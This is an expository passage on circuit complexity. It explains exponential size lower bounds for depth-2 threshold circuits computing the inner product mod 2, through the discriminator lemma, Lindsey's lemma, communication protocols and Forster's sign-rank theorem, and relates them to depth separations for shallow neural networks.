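# Size lower bounds for depth-2 threshold circuits and their transfer to approximation by shallow neural networks

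## Threshold circuits, neural networks and what a size lower bound says

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many simple units a device needs to compute a given function. One of the oldest devices it studies is the threshold circuit. Each of the circuit's units, called a threshold gate, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed value and 0 otherwise. A size lower bound is a theorem that every circuit of some kind that computes some function has at least a certain number of gates. Artificial neural networks consist of very similar units, and since the 1990s researchers have looked for ways to turn lower bounds for threshold circuits into lower bounds for networks. The two models differ in several ways that look minor, but most of the effort in transferring a bound goes into handling those differences.

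### Threshold gates and depth-2 circuits

A threshold gate on bits x₁, …, xₙ has real weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold t, and it outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t. With two inputs and both weights equal to 1, the threshold t = 2 gives AND and t = 1 gives OR. No choice of weights and threshold gives exclusive or. Outputting 1 on 10 and 01 requires w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t, and outputting 0 on 00 requires t > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the gate also outputs 1 on 11, where exclusive or is 0. Threshold gates date from the 1940s, when they served as a model of a nerve cell that either fires or does not (Kane and Williams, 2015, *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*).

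A depth-2 threshold circuit has a layer of threshold gates that take the n input bits, and one more threshold gate that takes the outputs of that layer and gives the answer. Two layers are enough to compute any Boolean function (any function from bit strings to 0 or 1) if the number of gates is unlimited. The first layer can have one gate for each input string on which the function is 1, with weights chosen so that the gate outputs 1 on that string alone, and the output gate can compute OR. This construction can take 2^n gates, so the question is whether a circuit can compute the function with few gates, which conventionally means at most polynomially many in n.

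Small circuits cannot compute most functions. Kane and Williams give an upper bound of 2^(O(n²s)) on the number of different functions that circuits with s gates can compute. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits, so nearly all of them need on the order of 2^n/n² gates. But this argument does not identify a hard function. A useful lower bound applies to an explicit function, one that has a short description and that a computer can evaluate quickly. Size here means the number of gates, though some theorems instead count wires, the connections between gates.

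Any threshold gate on n bits can be written with integer weights of magnitude at most 2^(O(n log n)), and some gates need weights that large, as *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) notes in reviewing the older literature. Because the size of the weights matters a great deal, complexity theorists distinguish two kinds of gate. A THR gate is a threshold gate with arbitrary real weights, and a MAJ gate is a threshold gate whose weights are integers bounded by a polynomial in n. MAJ is short for "majority", after the plain majority gate, which outputs 1 when more of its input bits are 1 than 0 (the definition that Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) use in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*). A plain majority gate can produce any polynomially bounded integer weights with polynomially many wires, because a bit that enters the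 gate five times has weight 5 and a negated bit supplies a negative weight.

The notation for a depth-2 circuit gives the output gate first. A THR∘MAJ circuit has a THR gate on top of a layer of MAJ gates, a MAJ∘THR circuit has the reverse, and a THR∘THR circuit has no limit on any weight.

### Depth-2 networks

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, write a depth-2 network as

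N(x) = v₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + vₘσ(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ),

where x is now a vector of real numbers, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of its coordinates, and σ is the activation function. Common choices of σ are the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max{z, 0}; the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1; and the threshold function itself. Each of the m terms is a neuron, and together they form the hidden layer. The output is a plain weighted sum of what the neurons produce, with no activation applied to it.

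*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) defines the depth of a network as the number of hidden layers plus one, its width as the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer, and its size as the total number of neurons. A depth-2 network thus has one hidden layer. Even if its neurons are threshold gates, it is not a threshold circuit, because its output N(x) can be any real number. It becomes a circuit if we threshold the output, returning 1 when N(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The condition v₁g₁(x) + … + vₘgₘ(x) ≥ 1/2 is a single threshold gate with weights v₁, …, vₘ, applied to the gates g₁, …, gₘ of the hidden layer, so the circuit has depth 2, not 3.

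| | Depth-2 threshold circuit | Depth-2 network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | bits | real numbers, with a stated probability distribution |
| Hidden units | threshold gates, each giving 0 or 1 | neurons with activation σ, each giving a real number |
| Last unit | another threshold gate | a plain weighted sum |
| Answer | 0 or 1 | a real number |
| Success | the right answer on every input | a small average squared error |

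The last row uses average squared error (also called L2 error), which is the expected value of (N(x) − f(x))² for a network N, a target function f and an input x drawn from a given distribution. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, a network that always outputs 1/2 has error 1/4, so a size lower bound is informative only for errors below 1/4.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) shows how much the standard of success can matter, using a function that is hard only when it must be computed with infinite precision. The function assigns a different prime number to each of n input bits and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. A ReLU network of depth k and width w that computes this product exactly must satisfy w^k = Ω(2^n), meaning that w^k is at least a constant times 2^n, whatever its weights. Yet a threshold circuit of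 constant depth and polynomial size can compute the first N binary digits of the product, for any N polynomial in n.

An intermediate standard, between exactness and average error, requires a network's outputs on all inputs with answer 0 to lie below its outputs on all inputs with answer 1. A threshold placed between the two groups then gives the right answer on every input. The gap between the groups is the margin. Rough approximations of the neurons are good enough when the margin is large, but almost no error is allowed when it shrinks exponentially with n.

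Nearly every theorem about networks also involves a weight bound and a Lipschitz constant. A weight bound is a number C that no weight in the network exceeds in absolute value. A typical lower bound on the width has the form 2^(Ω(d)) divided by a polynomial in C, where d measures the dimension of the input. This lower bound is exponential in d when C is moderate, but trivial once C is a large enough exponential in d. The Lipschitz constant of a target function f measures how steep f gets, and is the smallest L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

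### The inner product function

Most of the circuit bounds that people have tried to transfer concern one function, the inner product modulo 2 (IP). It takes two d-bit strings x and y, so n = 2d bits in all, and equals 1 when the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd.

Let d = 3, x = 101 and y = 111. Both strings have a 1 in two positions, the first and third, and two is even, so IP(x, y) = 0. If the last bit of y is changed to give y = 110, both strings have a 1 only in the first position, and IP(x, y) = 1. In a single position, one of the four possible pairs of bits is 11. Exactly one position has 11 in 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 64 possible inputs, and all three positions do in 1 input, so IP equals 1 on 28 inputs and 0 on the other 36. The function is already close to balanced at d = 3, and for general d it equals 0 on a fraction 1/2 + 2^(−(d+1)) of all inputs.

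With x fixed, IP becomes a parity, a function that is 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1. For x = 101 it is the parity of y₁ and y₃, and for x = 110 it is the parity of y₁ and y₂. About d threshold gates are enough to compute any one of these parities, where d is the number of bits it depends on. In Eldan and Shamir's construction, the k-th gate outputs 1 when at least k of the bits are 1, and the outputs are added with alternating signs +1, −1, +1, and so on. If exactly three bits are 1, the first three gates output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If exactly two are, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The sum is already the parity, so no threshold is needed on top.

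With two hidden layers, the same trick computes IP. In the first hidden layer, one gate per position computes the AND of xᵢ and yᵢ by testing whether xᵢ + yᵢ ≥ 2. In the second, the k-th of d gates tests whether at least k of these ANDs are 1. The output gate takes the alternating sum of the second-layer gates and compares it with 1/2. For x = 101 and y = 111, the AND gates give 1, 0, 1, the second-layer gates give 1, 1, 0, and the alternating sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, the correct value. The depth-3 circuit has 2d + 1 gates, and all its weights are +1 or −1. The construction also works for real-valued neurons. In the ReLU network of Safran and colleagues, the second hidden layer builds a zigzag function of the count that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

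A circuit with one hidden layer has no separate layer for computing the ANDs. The quantity to count is a sum of products, x₁y₁ + … + x_d·y_d, but a gate in the first layer can only compare a weighted sum of the individual bits with a threshold. Gates that count correctly for x = 101 don't work for x = 110, and the same gates must handle all 2^d strings x. This is only an intuition, since a cleverer circuit might work in some other way. But Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that no depth-2 circuit of polynomial size with polynomially bounded weights computes IP. Later work proved an exponential bound even when only one of the two layers has small weights.

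A depth separation consists of an upper bound, which gives a small circuit or network of one depth for some function, and a lower bound, which rules out small ones of lesser depth. Separations for networks usually show that a depth-3 network of polynomial width can approximate the function, while a depth-2 network needs exponential width to get below some fixed error.

### Why the circuit bound does not apply to networks directly

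A circuit lower bound for IP does not by itself show that IP is hard for depth-2 networks. Eldan and Shamir warn that lower bounds for Boolean circuits "do not readily translate to neural networks of ...", which take real inputs and express continuous functions. Their example, parity, shows that a lower bound can fail completely when the type of unit changes. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, but the alternating sum above computes it with one hidden layer.

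Results don't pass freely from networks to circuits either. Safran (2026) points out in *Every Layer Counts* that networks already have depth separations whose counterparts for threshold circuits remain open. So a proof that starts from a circuit bound and ends with a statement about networks has to deal explicitly with each of the four differences between the models.

1. Real activations. The bound for IP concerns gates that output a single bit, and a ReLU or sigmoid neuron can pass on much more than that. The gain is sometimes real. Threshold circuits for IP need at least linearly many gates at any depth, while *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* contains a sigmoid network for it with only O(√(n log n)) neurons, though its depth grows with n and its weights have no limit.

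2. Average error. A network with an average squared error of 1/100 on a 0/1 target can be off by 1/2 or more on up to 4% of the inputs. For IP with d = 50, that is about 5 × 10²⁸ pairs of strings. A theorem about circuits that are right on every input does not exclude such a network.

3. Continuous inputs. Under a distribution with a density, the strings of zeros and ones have probability zero. A network could approximate its target very well on average and still be wildly wrong on every one of them.

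4. Smooth targets. IP can change from 0 to 1 between neighbouring corners of the cube, which are at distance 1. To fit the cube inside a ball of radius 1, one has to shrink it by a factor of order √d, and the Lipschitz constant then grows like √d. Safran and colleagues object to such growth because it blurs the cause of the hardness: the network may be failing because the target is steep and not because the dimension is high.

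James Martens gave an early hint that a transfer might work. After Eldan and Shamir first posted their paper, he told them that the proof technique of Hajnal and colleagues, together with two other papers, might show that IP is hard even to approximate with continuous activations, if the activation is regular enough and the weights are polynomial in d. Safran and colleagues have since closed all four gaps in one theorem, for a target on the unit ball, though they too assume a bound on the weights.

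This route still needs that assumption because the circuit lower bounds need it. No exponential lower bound is known for any explicit function against THR∘THR circuits, where the weights are unrestricted. The best bound, due to Chen and colleagues, is roughly n^2.5 gates. Eldan and Shamir's separation holds for depth-2 networks with arbitrary weights, but they prove it by Fourier analysis of a function that depends only on the Euclidean norm of its input, without using circuits.

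## Proving the exponential bound when the output weights are small

*Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) proves that a depth-2 threshold circuit for IP needs exponentially many gates when its output gate has small integer weights. The first-layer gates may have any weights, so the theorem covers MAJ∘THR circuits. Safran and colleagues use it as the last step in proving their lower bound for networks.

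If an output gate with small weights computes a function, at least one of the gates below it must agree with that function on slightly more than half of the inputs. But the values of IP are so evenly mixed that no threshold gate agrees with it on more than half of the inputs plus an exponentially small fraction. Hajnal and colleagues use this to obtain a lower bound of about 2^(d/3) gates for unrestricted first-layer weights. Dividing one region of a matrix more finely than they did raises the bound to about 2^(d/2).

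### One gate must correlate with the function

Writing the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1 turns IP into F(x, y) = (−1)^IP(x, y). The correlation of a gate h with F is the average of F·h over uniformly random inputs, which equals the fraction of inputs on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one, since the output gate can give h a negative weight.

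Let the output gate have integer weights a₁, …, aₛ on the first-layer gates h₁, …, hₛ, and let w = |a₁| + … + |aₛ| be its total weight. If the circuit computes a balanced function F on every input, then by the discriminator lemma some hᵢ has a correlation with F of at least 1/w in absolute value.

The shortest proof is the one in Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov, in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*. F is the sign of the sum

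S = a₀ + a₁h₁ + … + aₛhₛ,

where the constant a₀ comes from the threshold. S is an integer, and a suitable choice of a₀ keeps it from ever being zero. Since F has the same sign as S, the product F·S equals |S|, which is at least 1 on every input. Averaging over the inputs gives

1 ≤ a₀E[F] + a₁E[F·h₁] + … + aₛE[F·hₛ].

The threshold term, which is the first on the right, vanishes when F is balanced. The other terms add up to at most w times the largest |E[F·hᵢ]|, so the largest correlation is at least 1/w. IP is very slightly unbalanced, with E[F] = 2^(−d), so its threshold term is at most w·2^(−d), which is negligible unless w is close to 2^d.

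The lemma is tight for exclusive or. The circuit that subtracts AND from OR computes this function with total weight w = 2. OR agrees with exclusive or on three of the four inputs, so their correlation is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. AND agrees with it on one input, so their correlation is −1/2. Both correlations have absolute value 1/w, the minimum that the lemma guarantees for at least one gate.

If the output gate takes a plain majority vote, w is the number of gates s, so some gate has correlation at least 1/s. If the output weights go up to W, the guarantee weakens to 1/(sW).

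The proof works for any input distribution, and Goldmann and colleagues also prove a converse. If a family of gates is closed under negation, and under every distribution on n input bits some gate in the family has correlation at least ε with F, then F is a threshold of gates from the family with total weight at most 2n/ε². Their proof uses a game in which one player picks an input and the other picks a gate. By the min-max theorem, some random mixture of gates has good average agreement with F on every input, and a majority vote among 2n/ε² samples from that mixture has a positive chance of being right on all 2^n inputs. So if a function is hard to compute with small output weights, there is a distribution under which every first-layer gate is nearly uncorrelated with it, and for IP the uniform distribution is one.

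### Large rectangles are almost balanced

The values of F form a matrix H with one row for each string x and one column for each string y, so H has 2^d rows and 2^d columns. Any two different rows are orthogonal. If x and x′ differ at position j, then flipping the bit yⱼ changes the sign of F(x, y)·F(x′, y), so the terms in the inner product of the two rows cancel in pairs. The inner product of a row with itself is 2^d. Therefore H·Hᵀ is 2^d times the identity matrix, and H stretches every vector by exactly 2^(d/2). This factor is the spectral norm of H, which is defined as the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector.

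That is remarkably small for a matrix of this size. The 2^d by 2^d matrix with +1 everywhere has spectral norm 2^d.

A rectangle consists of a set X of rows and a set Y of columns, which need not be adjacent. To add up the entries of H in the rectangle, multiply H by the 0/1 vector that marks Y and take the inner product with the 0/1 vector that marks X. These vectors have lengths √|Y| and √|X|. H stretches the first by 2^(d/2), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the absolute value of the sum by

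√(2^d·|X|·|Y|).

This is Lindsey's lemma. For d = 100, any half of the rows and any half of the columns form a rectangle with 2^198 entries. The sum of these entries is at most 2^149 in absolute value, so the numbers of +1s and −1s differ by at most a 2^−49 fraction of the entries.

Small rectangles can be completely unbalanced. If d is even, let X be the set of strings x that are 0 in the second half of their positions, and let Y be the set of strings y that are 0 in the first half. No position has a 1 in both strings, so all 2^d entries of this rectangle are +1. The bound from Lindsey's lemma is also exactly 2^d here, so the lemma cannot be improved in general. For the lemma to be useful, most of a gate's inputs must be covered by not too many rectangles, each with far more than 2^d entries.

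### A threshold gate is a staircase

A threshold gate on (x, y) outputs 1 when a weighted sum a(x) of the bits of x, plus a weighted sum of the bits of y, reaches the threshold. Moving the second sum to the other side turns this condition into a(x) ≥ b(y). If we sort the rows by a(x) and the columns by b(y), both in increasing order, the 1s in each row form an initial stretch that never gets shorter from one row to the next, so the region of 1s is a staircase. Lindsey's lemma still applies after this reordering because it holds for any sets of rows and columns.

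To cut the staircase into rectangles, we split the columns into a left and a right half. The rows whose stretches cover the whole left half form the first rectangle with those columns, and the rest of their stretches lies in the right half. The other rows' stretches lie entirely in the left half. This leaves two smaller staircases that share no rows or columns, and we cut each in the same way. After d rounds of halving, every block is one column wide, and only rows on which the gate always outputs 1 can have an entry left over. In effect, this splits each stretch according to the binary form of its length, so a stretch of 13 columns out of 16 is cut into pieces of 8, 4 and 1.

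For d = 2, consider the gate that tests whether x ≥ y as binary numbers. It has weights 2 and 1 on the bits of x, −2 and −1 on the bits of y, and threshold 0. In the matrix below, A marks the rectangle from the first round, B marks the two rectangles from the second, and C marks the leftover entry.

| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | +1 (B) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| x = 01 | +1 (A) | −1 (A) | +1 | −1 |
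| x = 10 | +1 (A) | +1 (A) | −1 (B) | −1 |
| x = 11 | +1 (A) | −1 (A) | −1 (B) | +1 (C) |

The ten marked entries add up to 2. The gate agrees with IP on 8 of the 16 inputs, so its correlation with IP is 0.

In general, the rectangles from one round have disjoint rows and disjoint columns. Call them X₁×Y₁, X₂×Y₂ and so on. By Lindsey's lemma and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, their entries add up to at most

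2^(d/2)·(√(|X₁||Y₁|) + √(|X₂||Y₂|) + …) ≤ 2^(d/2)·√(2^d·2^(d−1)) = 2^(3d/2)/√2.

The factor 2^(d−1) appears because each round takes only the left halves of its blocks, which make up half of all columns. This step needs the disjointness because late rounds can contain exponentially many rectangles, and adding a separate worst-case bound for each would give far too large a total.

There are d rounds, and the leftover column contributes at most 2^d. Dividing by the 2^(2d) inputs, and converting from 0/1 to ±1 outputs (which doubles the main term), gives

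|correlation of any threshold gate with IP| ≤ √2·d·2^(−d/2) + 3·2^(−d).

This bound does not depend on the gate's weights, because they matter only in determining the order of the rows and columns, and the bound holds for every order.

Hajnal and colleagues cut the staircase more coarsely. They divide the matrix into squares with sides of length 2^(2d/3), and the edge of the staircase passes through at most 2·2^(d/3) of them. They count every entry in those squares at full value and cover the rest of the staircase with 2^(d/3) long rectangles. The total is 3·2^(5d/3), so the correlation is of order 2^(−d/3). When the first-layer weights are also small, the sum a(x) takes only polynomially many values, so a simpler cut with one rectangle per value is enough and improves the exponent from d/3 to nearly d/2.

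### The bound for IP

Putting the two halves together, a circuit with s first-layer gates and output weights of at most W in absolute value can compute IP only if

s·W ≥ 2^(d/2)/(√2·d),

up to a correction that vanishes as d grows. For d = 100 and a plain majority vote at the output, the right-hand side is about 8 × 10¹², so the circuit needs on the order of 10¹³ gates. With two hidden layers, 201 gates are enough for the same function. Output weights of up to 1,000 would lower the requirement to 8 × 10⁹ gates, and polynomial weights in general remove only a polynomial factor. The coarser cut of Hajnal and colleagues gives about 2 × 10⁹ gates for the majority vote.

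The true size is still unknown. In *On the Size of Depth-Two Threshold Circuits*, Amano (2020) constructs MAJ∘THR circuits for IP with O(1.899^d) gates, while the lower bound grows like 1.414^d. For d = 100, that leaves a range from roughly 10¹³ to 10²⁸. The construction uses exact threshold gates, which test whether a weighted sum equals a given value. Amano notes that, by the discriminator lemma, the size of any circuit of this kind must grow at least about as fast as 1.414^d. This is because, in the staircase picture, the inputs on which an exact gate outputs 1 already form rectangles with disjoint rows and columns, so a single round of the argument bounds the gate's correlation, without the factor d.

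The hardness of IP also implies that other functions are hard. Hajnal and colleagues reduce IP to multiplication by writing the bits of x into one number and the bits of y, in reverse order, into another, with about log d zeros between neighbouring bits. The zeros leave room for carries, so one digit in the middle of the product is exactly IP(x, y). An n-bit number can hold about n/log n bits spaced this way, so depth-2 circuits with polynomial weights need 2^(Ω(n/log n)) gates to multiply two n-bit numbers. A similar reduction gives a lower bound of 2^(Ω(n)) for deciding whether a graph with n vertices is connected.

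### Why the first-layer weights do not matter

First-layer weights are irrelevant for functions other than IP too. Goldmann and colleagues proved that polynomial-size MAJ∘THR and MAJ∘MAJ circuits compute the same functions, so large first-layer weights reduce circuit size by at most a polynomial factor when the output weights are small.

Their proof replaces each heavy gate by a sum of light ones. A heavy gate outputs the sign of an integer r, a weighted sum of the inputs that may be exponentially large. For each scale l, they build a small group of light gates whose outputs sum to twice the sign of r if |r| lies between 2^l and 2^(l+1). These gates can have small weights because they leave out the terms of r that are too small to matter at that scale and those so large that they only add multiples of a fixed power of two. For most values of r, the groups for all the other scales output 0,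 so all the groups together sum to twice the sign of r.

For some values of r, a group responds at the wrong scale. Goldmann and colleagues therefore multiply r by a random positive integer, which preserves its sign but scrambles its binary digits. Each group is then wrong with only polynomially small probability. When the results for polynomially many multipliers are added up, a concentration inequality shows that some fixed choice of multipliers works for every value of r. The heavy gate is now a sum of polynomially many light gates, up to a constant factor and a small relative error.

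This error is harmless because the output weights are small. The output gate's sum is a nonzero integer, so it is at least 1 away from zero, and polynomially many errors cannot change its sign if each is at most a small enough inverse polynomial. With exponentially large output weights, the errors could be large enough to change the sign.

With this theorem, one could prove a superpolynomial bound for MAJ∘THR by considering only small weights. But the conversion loses a sizeable polynomial factor, and the staircase argument gives the exponent d/2 directly.

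### The same proof as a communication protocol

Nisan (1994), in *The communication complexity of threshold gates*, proves an exponential bound for MAJ∘THR circuits with a different-looking argument. In it, two players share random strings. One holds x, the other holds y, and they want to compute IP(x, y) while exchanging few bits.

The players can evaluate a threshold gate with little communication, whatever its weights. Each player adds up the part of the sum that depends on their own bits. For a gate on m inputs with integer weights, they must then decide which of two integers of O(m log m) bits is larger. They use binary search to find the highest binary digit at which the integers differ. At each step, they test whether two prefixes are equal by comparing the parities of the same random selection of digits in each. Equal prefixes always pass, and unequal ones fail half the time, so a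 few repetitions make the test fairly reliable.

The search has O(log m) steps, and a wrong answer early on could make the result wrong. Nisan and Muli Safra, who found the protocol together, use a search method that tolerates such errors. Before each step, the players check that the target is still within the current interval, and they backtrack if it is not (Viola 2013, *The communication complexity of addition*). The whole protocol takes O(log m) bits, which Viola proves is optimal up to a constant factor.

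Suppose that a majority vote of s threshold gates computes IP. The players pick one gate at random and evaluate it. At least (s + 1)/2 of the gates are right on any input, so the chosen gate is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2s). If the players evaluate it with an error of at most 1/(4s), they still answer correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(4s), after exchanging O(log d + log s) bits. But any protocol that computes IP with probability 1/2 + δ requires at least d/2 − log(1/δ) bits. With δ = 1/(4s), this means that s must be 2^(Ω(d)).

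Nisan's proof uses the same two ingredients as the earlier one. Picking a random gate is the discriminator lemma. The communication bound for IP is Lindsey's lemma, since a protocol that exchanges c bits divides the matrix into at most 2^c rectangles and must give a constant answer on each. Nisan's version gives a smaller exponent, because evaluating a gate to within an error of 1/(4s) takes a multiple of log s bits. But it also applies to deeper circuits. Having the players evaluate every gate in turn gives a lower bound of Ω(d/log d) gates for IP at any depth, and the same bound for deciding whether two sets intersect.

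Kane and Williams credit Nisan with extending the exponential bound to arbitrary first-layer weights, though the 1993 paper by Hajnal and colleagues also outlines a proof of that extension.

A protocol that uses less communication recovers the exponent d/2. Siu and Bruck showed that the comparison of two n-bit numbers is a weighted sum of parities whose coefficients have total size O(n). Goldmann and colleagues therefore let the players pick one of these parities at random and evaluate it, which takes a constant number of bits and gives an advantage of order 1/n. For a threshold gate on (x, y), the players can replace their sums with ranks, which have about d bits. The advantage for a majority vote of s gates is then of order 1/(ds), and comparing it with the bound for IP gives s ≥ 2^(d/2)/O(d), the same result as the finer staircase cut.

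Both routes lose a factor of d, and a better way of cutting would not avoid this. *Factorization Norms and Hereditary Discrepancy* (2014) proves that the N by N staircase matrix has a factorization norm of order log N, which is of order d when N = 2^d. Up to a constant, this norm is the smallest total weight needed to write a matrix as a weighted sum of pieces, each a function of the row times a function of the column, with both functions taking values in [-1, 1]. Threshold gates may correlate even less with IP than the bound allows, but proving this would require some property of IP beyond its spectral norm.

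A related quantity is the discrepancy of a matrix, which measures how well simple test functions can correlate with it. *The Discrepancy of Greater-Than* (Srinivasan and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that the N by N staircase has discrepancy π/(2 ln N), up to lower-order terms, which is about 0.023 for N = 2^100. The discrepancy of IP at the same size is at most 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). By this measure IP is far more complicated than the staircase, and the lower bound exploits that difference.

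### An average-case bound for gates, a worst-case bound for circuits

The correlation bound implies that, for d = 100, every threshold gate agrees with IP on a uniformly random input with probability within 7 × 10^(−14) of one half. This is much stronger than the fact that no single gate computes IP, and it also limits how well a weighted sum of gates can approximate IP in squared error.

For a whole circuit, however, the argument assumes the circuit is always correct, because the proof of the discriminator lemma requires F·S ≥ 1 on every input. Where the circuit is wrong, F·S can be as low as about −2w, so the proof may fail if the circuit errs on more than one input in 2w. Since w is at least the number of gates, even a tiny error rate can invalidate the argument.

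Small circuits can do noticeably better than chance. One such circuit has d hidden gates, which compute the ANDs of xᵢ and yᵢ, and an output gate that tests whether at least d/4 of them are 1. For d = 100 it agrees with IP on about 54.6% of inputs, because the number of ANDs equal to 1 clusters around 25 and the cut-off falls between an even and an odd count. Each hidden gate alone predicts IP almost no better than chance. Hajnal and colleagues use a randomised version of this construction to show that polynomial-size depth-2 circuits with access to random bits can compute IP with a polynomially small advantage on every input, while deterministic circuits of that size cannot compute it.

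The sum S stays away from zero because it is an integer, but a weighted sum of real-valued sigmoid neurons need not. For this reason, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* finds no version of the discriminator lemma that carries over to sigmoid circuits. Bounds against MAJ∘MAJ do apply to a sigmoid circuit if its weights are polynomial and it separates the two answers by at least an inverse polynomial margin.

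### Where large output weights break the argument

Once the total output weight w reaches 2^(d/2), the discriminator lemma guarantees only a gate with correlation 2^(−d/2), which the bound for threshold gates does not exclude. The argument therefore cannot rule out even circuits with very few gates.

A better proof of the lemma could not remove this limitation. Goldmann and colleagues describe a function of 4n² + 2n bits that a single threshold gate computes from 4n² parities of two bits each, using weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). Each parity is an OR minus an AND, so a THR∘MAJ circuit with 8n² first-layer gates computes the function. But under some input distribution, each of those gates has correlation at most O(√n·2^(−n/2)) with the function, so the circuit works only because of the exponential weights that combine them. Any depth-2 circuit that computes the same function with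 s gates and no weight above w must satisfy s·w² = Ω(2^(n/2)/n^(5/2)). So polynomial-size MAJ∘THR circuits are strictly weaker than polynomial-size THR∘MAJ circuits.

The players can still pick a gate with probability proportional to its weight, but their advantage may now be exponentially small. Chattopadhyay and Mande point out in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* that the players would then have to evaluate the chosen gate with an error even smaller than this advantage, and no protocol with little communication seems to do that for a threshold gate with large weights of its own. If the first-layer weights are small, the players can evaluate the gate without error, and IP is still provably hard, though the proof uses the sign-rank of the whole matrix instead of the correlation of single gates.

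## Proving the bound when only the first-layer weights are small

No single gate in a THR∘MAJ circuit needs to correlate noticeably with the function, so a lower-bound proof has to treat all the gates together. Matrix rank makes this possible. A first-layer gate with small weights has a low-rank matrix. The output gate adds up these matrices, and multiplying one of them by a huge weight does not change its rank, so the sum for a small circuit also has low rank. It remains to prove that no low-rank matrix has the same signs as the IP matrix.

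### Sign-rank

A matrix has rank at most r if we can choose a vector p(x) of r numbers for each row x and a vector q(y) of r numbers for each column y so that the entry at (x, y) is the inner product ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩. The sign-rank of a ±1 matrix is the smallest rank of a real matrix whose entries are all nonzero and match the signs of the ±1 matrix. It can be lower than the rank of the ±1 matrix because the entries can have any magnitude.

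For d = 2, the ±1 matrix of IP has rank 4, because its four rows are orthogonal. The matrix below has the same signs, but its first row is the sum of the other three, so its rank is 3.

| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 01 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| x = 10 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| x = 11 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Rank 2 is impossible. With r = 2, each row is a point in the plane, each column is a line through the origin, and the sign of an entry depends on which side of the line the point lies. Four lines cut the plane into at most eight sectors, and moving to a neighbouring sector changes one sign. Opposite sectors have opposite signs, so there are at most four patterns up to reversing all signs. The four rows of IP would have to use all four patterns. Two of the rows would then differ in a single column, possibly after reversing one of them.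 But any two rows of IP differ in exactly two columns, even if we reverse one of them. The sign-rank is therefore 3.

For larger r, the lines become hyperplanes through the origin in r-dimensional space. The sign-rank is the smallest r for which points and hyperplanes can be chosen so that each point lies on the required side of each hyperplane.

### From a circuit to a matrix of low rank

Suppose a THR∘MAJ circuit has s first-layer gates with integer weights of at most W in absolute value. Each gate compares a weighted sum a(x) of the bits of x with a quantity b(y) that depends only on y. Since a(x) is an integer between −Wd and Wd, it takes at most 2Wd + 1 values. Two strings with the same a(x) have identical rows in the gate's 0/1 matrix, so the matrix has at most 2Wd + 1 distinct rows and therefore rank at most 2Wd + 1.

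The output gate compares v₁g₁ + … + vₛgₛ with a threshold t. There are finitely many inputs, so we can lower t slightly to make sure that the sum never equals it. The matrix with entries

t − v₁g₁(x, y) − … − vₛgₛ(x, y)

is then positive where the circuit outputs 0 and negative where it outputs 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so if the circuit computes F,

sign-rank(F) ≤ s·(2Wd + 1) + 1.

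The bound no longer depends on the output weights. This way of bounding circuit size comes from Forster, Krause, Lokam and colleagues (2001), in *Relations Between Communication Complexity, Linear Arrangements, and Computational Complexity*.

### Forster's theorem

The other half of the argument is a lower bound on sign-rank. Forster (2001), in *A linear lower bound on the unbounded error probabilistic communication complexity*, proved that every ±1 matrix M with N rows and N columns satisfies

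sign-rank(M) ≥ N/‖M‖,

where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm. For IP, N = 2^d and ‖M‖ = 2^(d/2), so the sign-rank is at least 2^(d/2). (For d = 2 this gives 2, while the true value is 3.) Combining the two inequalities gives

s ≥ (2^(d/2) − 1)/(2Wd + 1).

For d = 100 and W = 1, the circuit needs about 5.6 × 10¹² gates, however large its output weights are. With a plain majority vote at the output and unrestricted first-layer weights, the bound was 8 × 10¹² gates. The bound for small first-layer weights also matters for neural networks, because *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that one kind of depth-2 sigmoid circuit is equivalent to THR∘MAJ.

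*Mathematical Methods in Theoretical CS Lecture 6*, by Hardt and Vijayaraghavan, presents a proof that estimates one sum in two ways. Suppose that M has sign-rank r, with vectors p(x) and q(y) in r dimensions such that ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩ always has the same sign as M(x, y). We can rescale every vector to length 1 without changing any sign. Let S be the sum of M(x, y)·⟨p(x), q(y)⟩ over all rows and columns. Because the signs match, S is also the sum of the absolute values |⟨p(x), q(y)⟩|.

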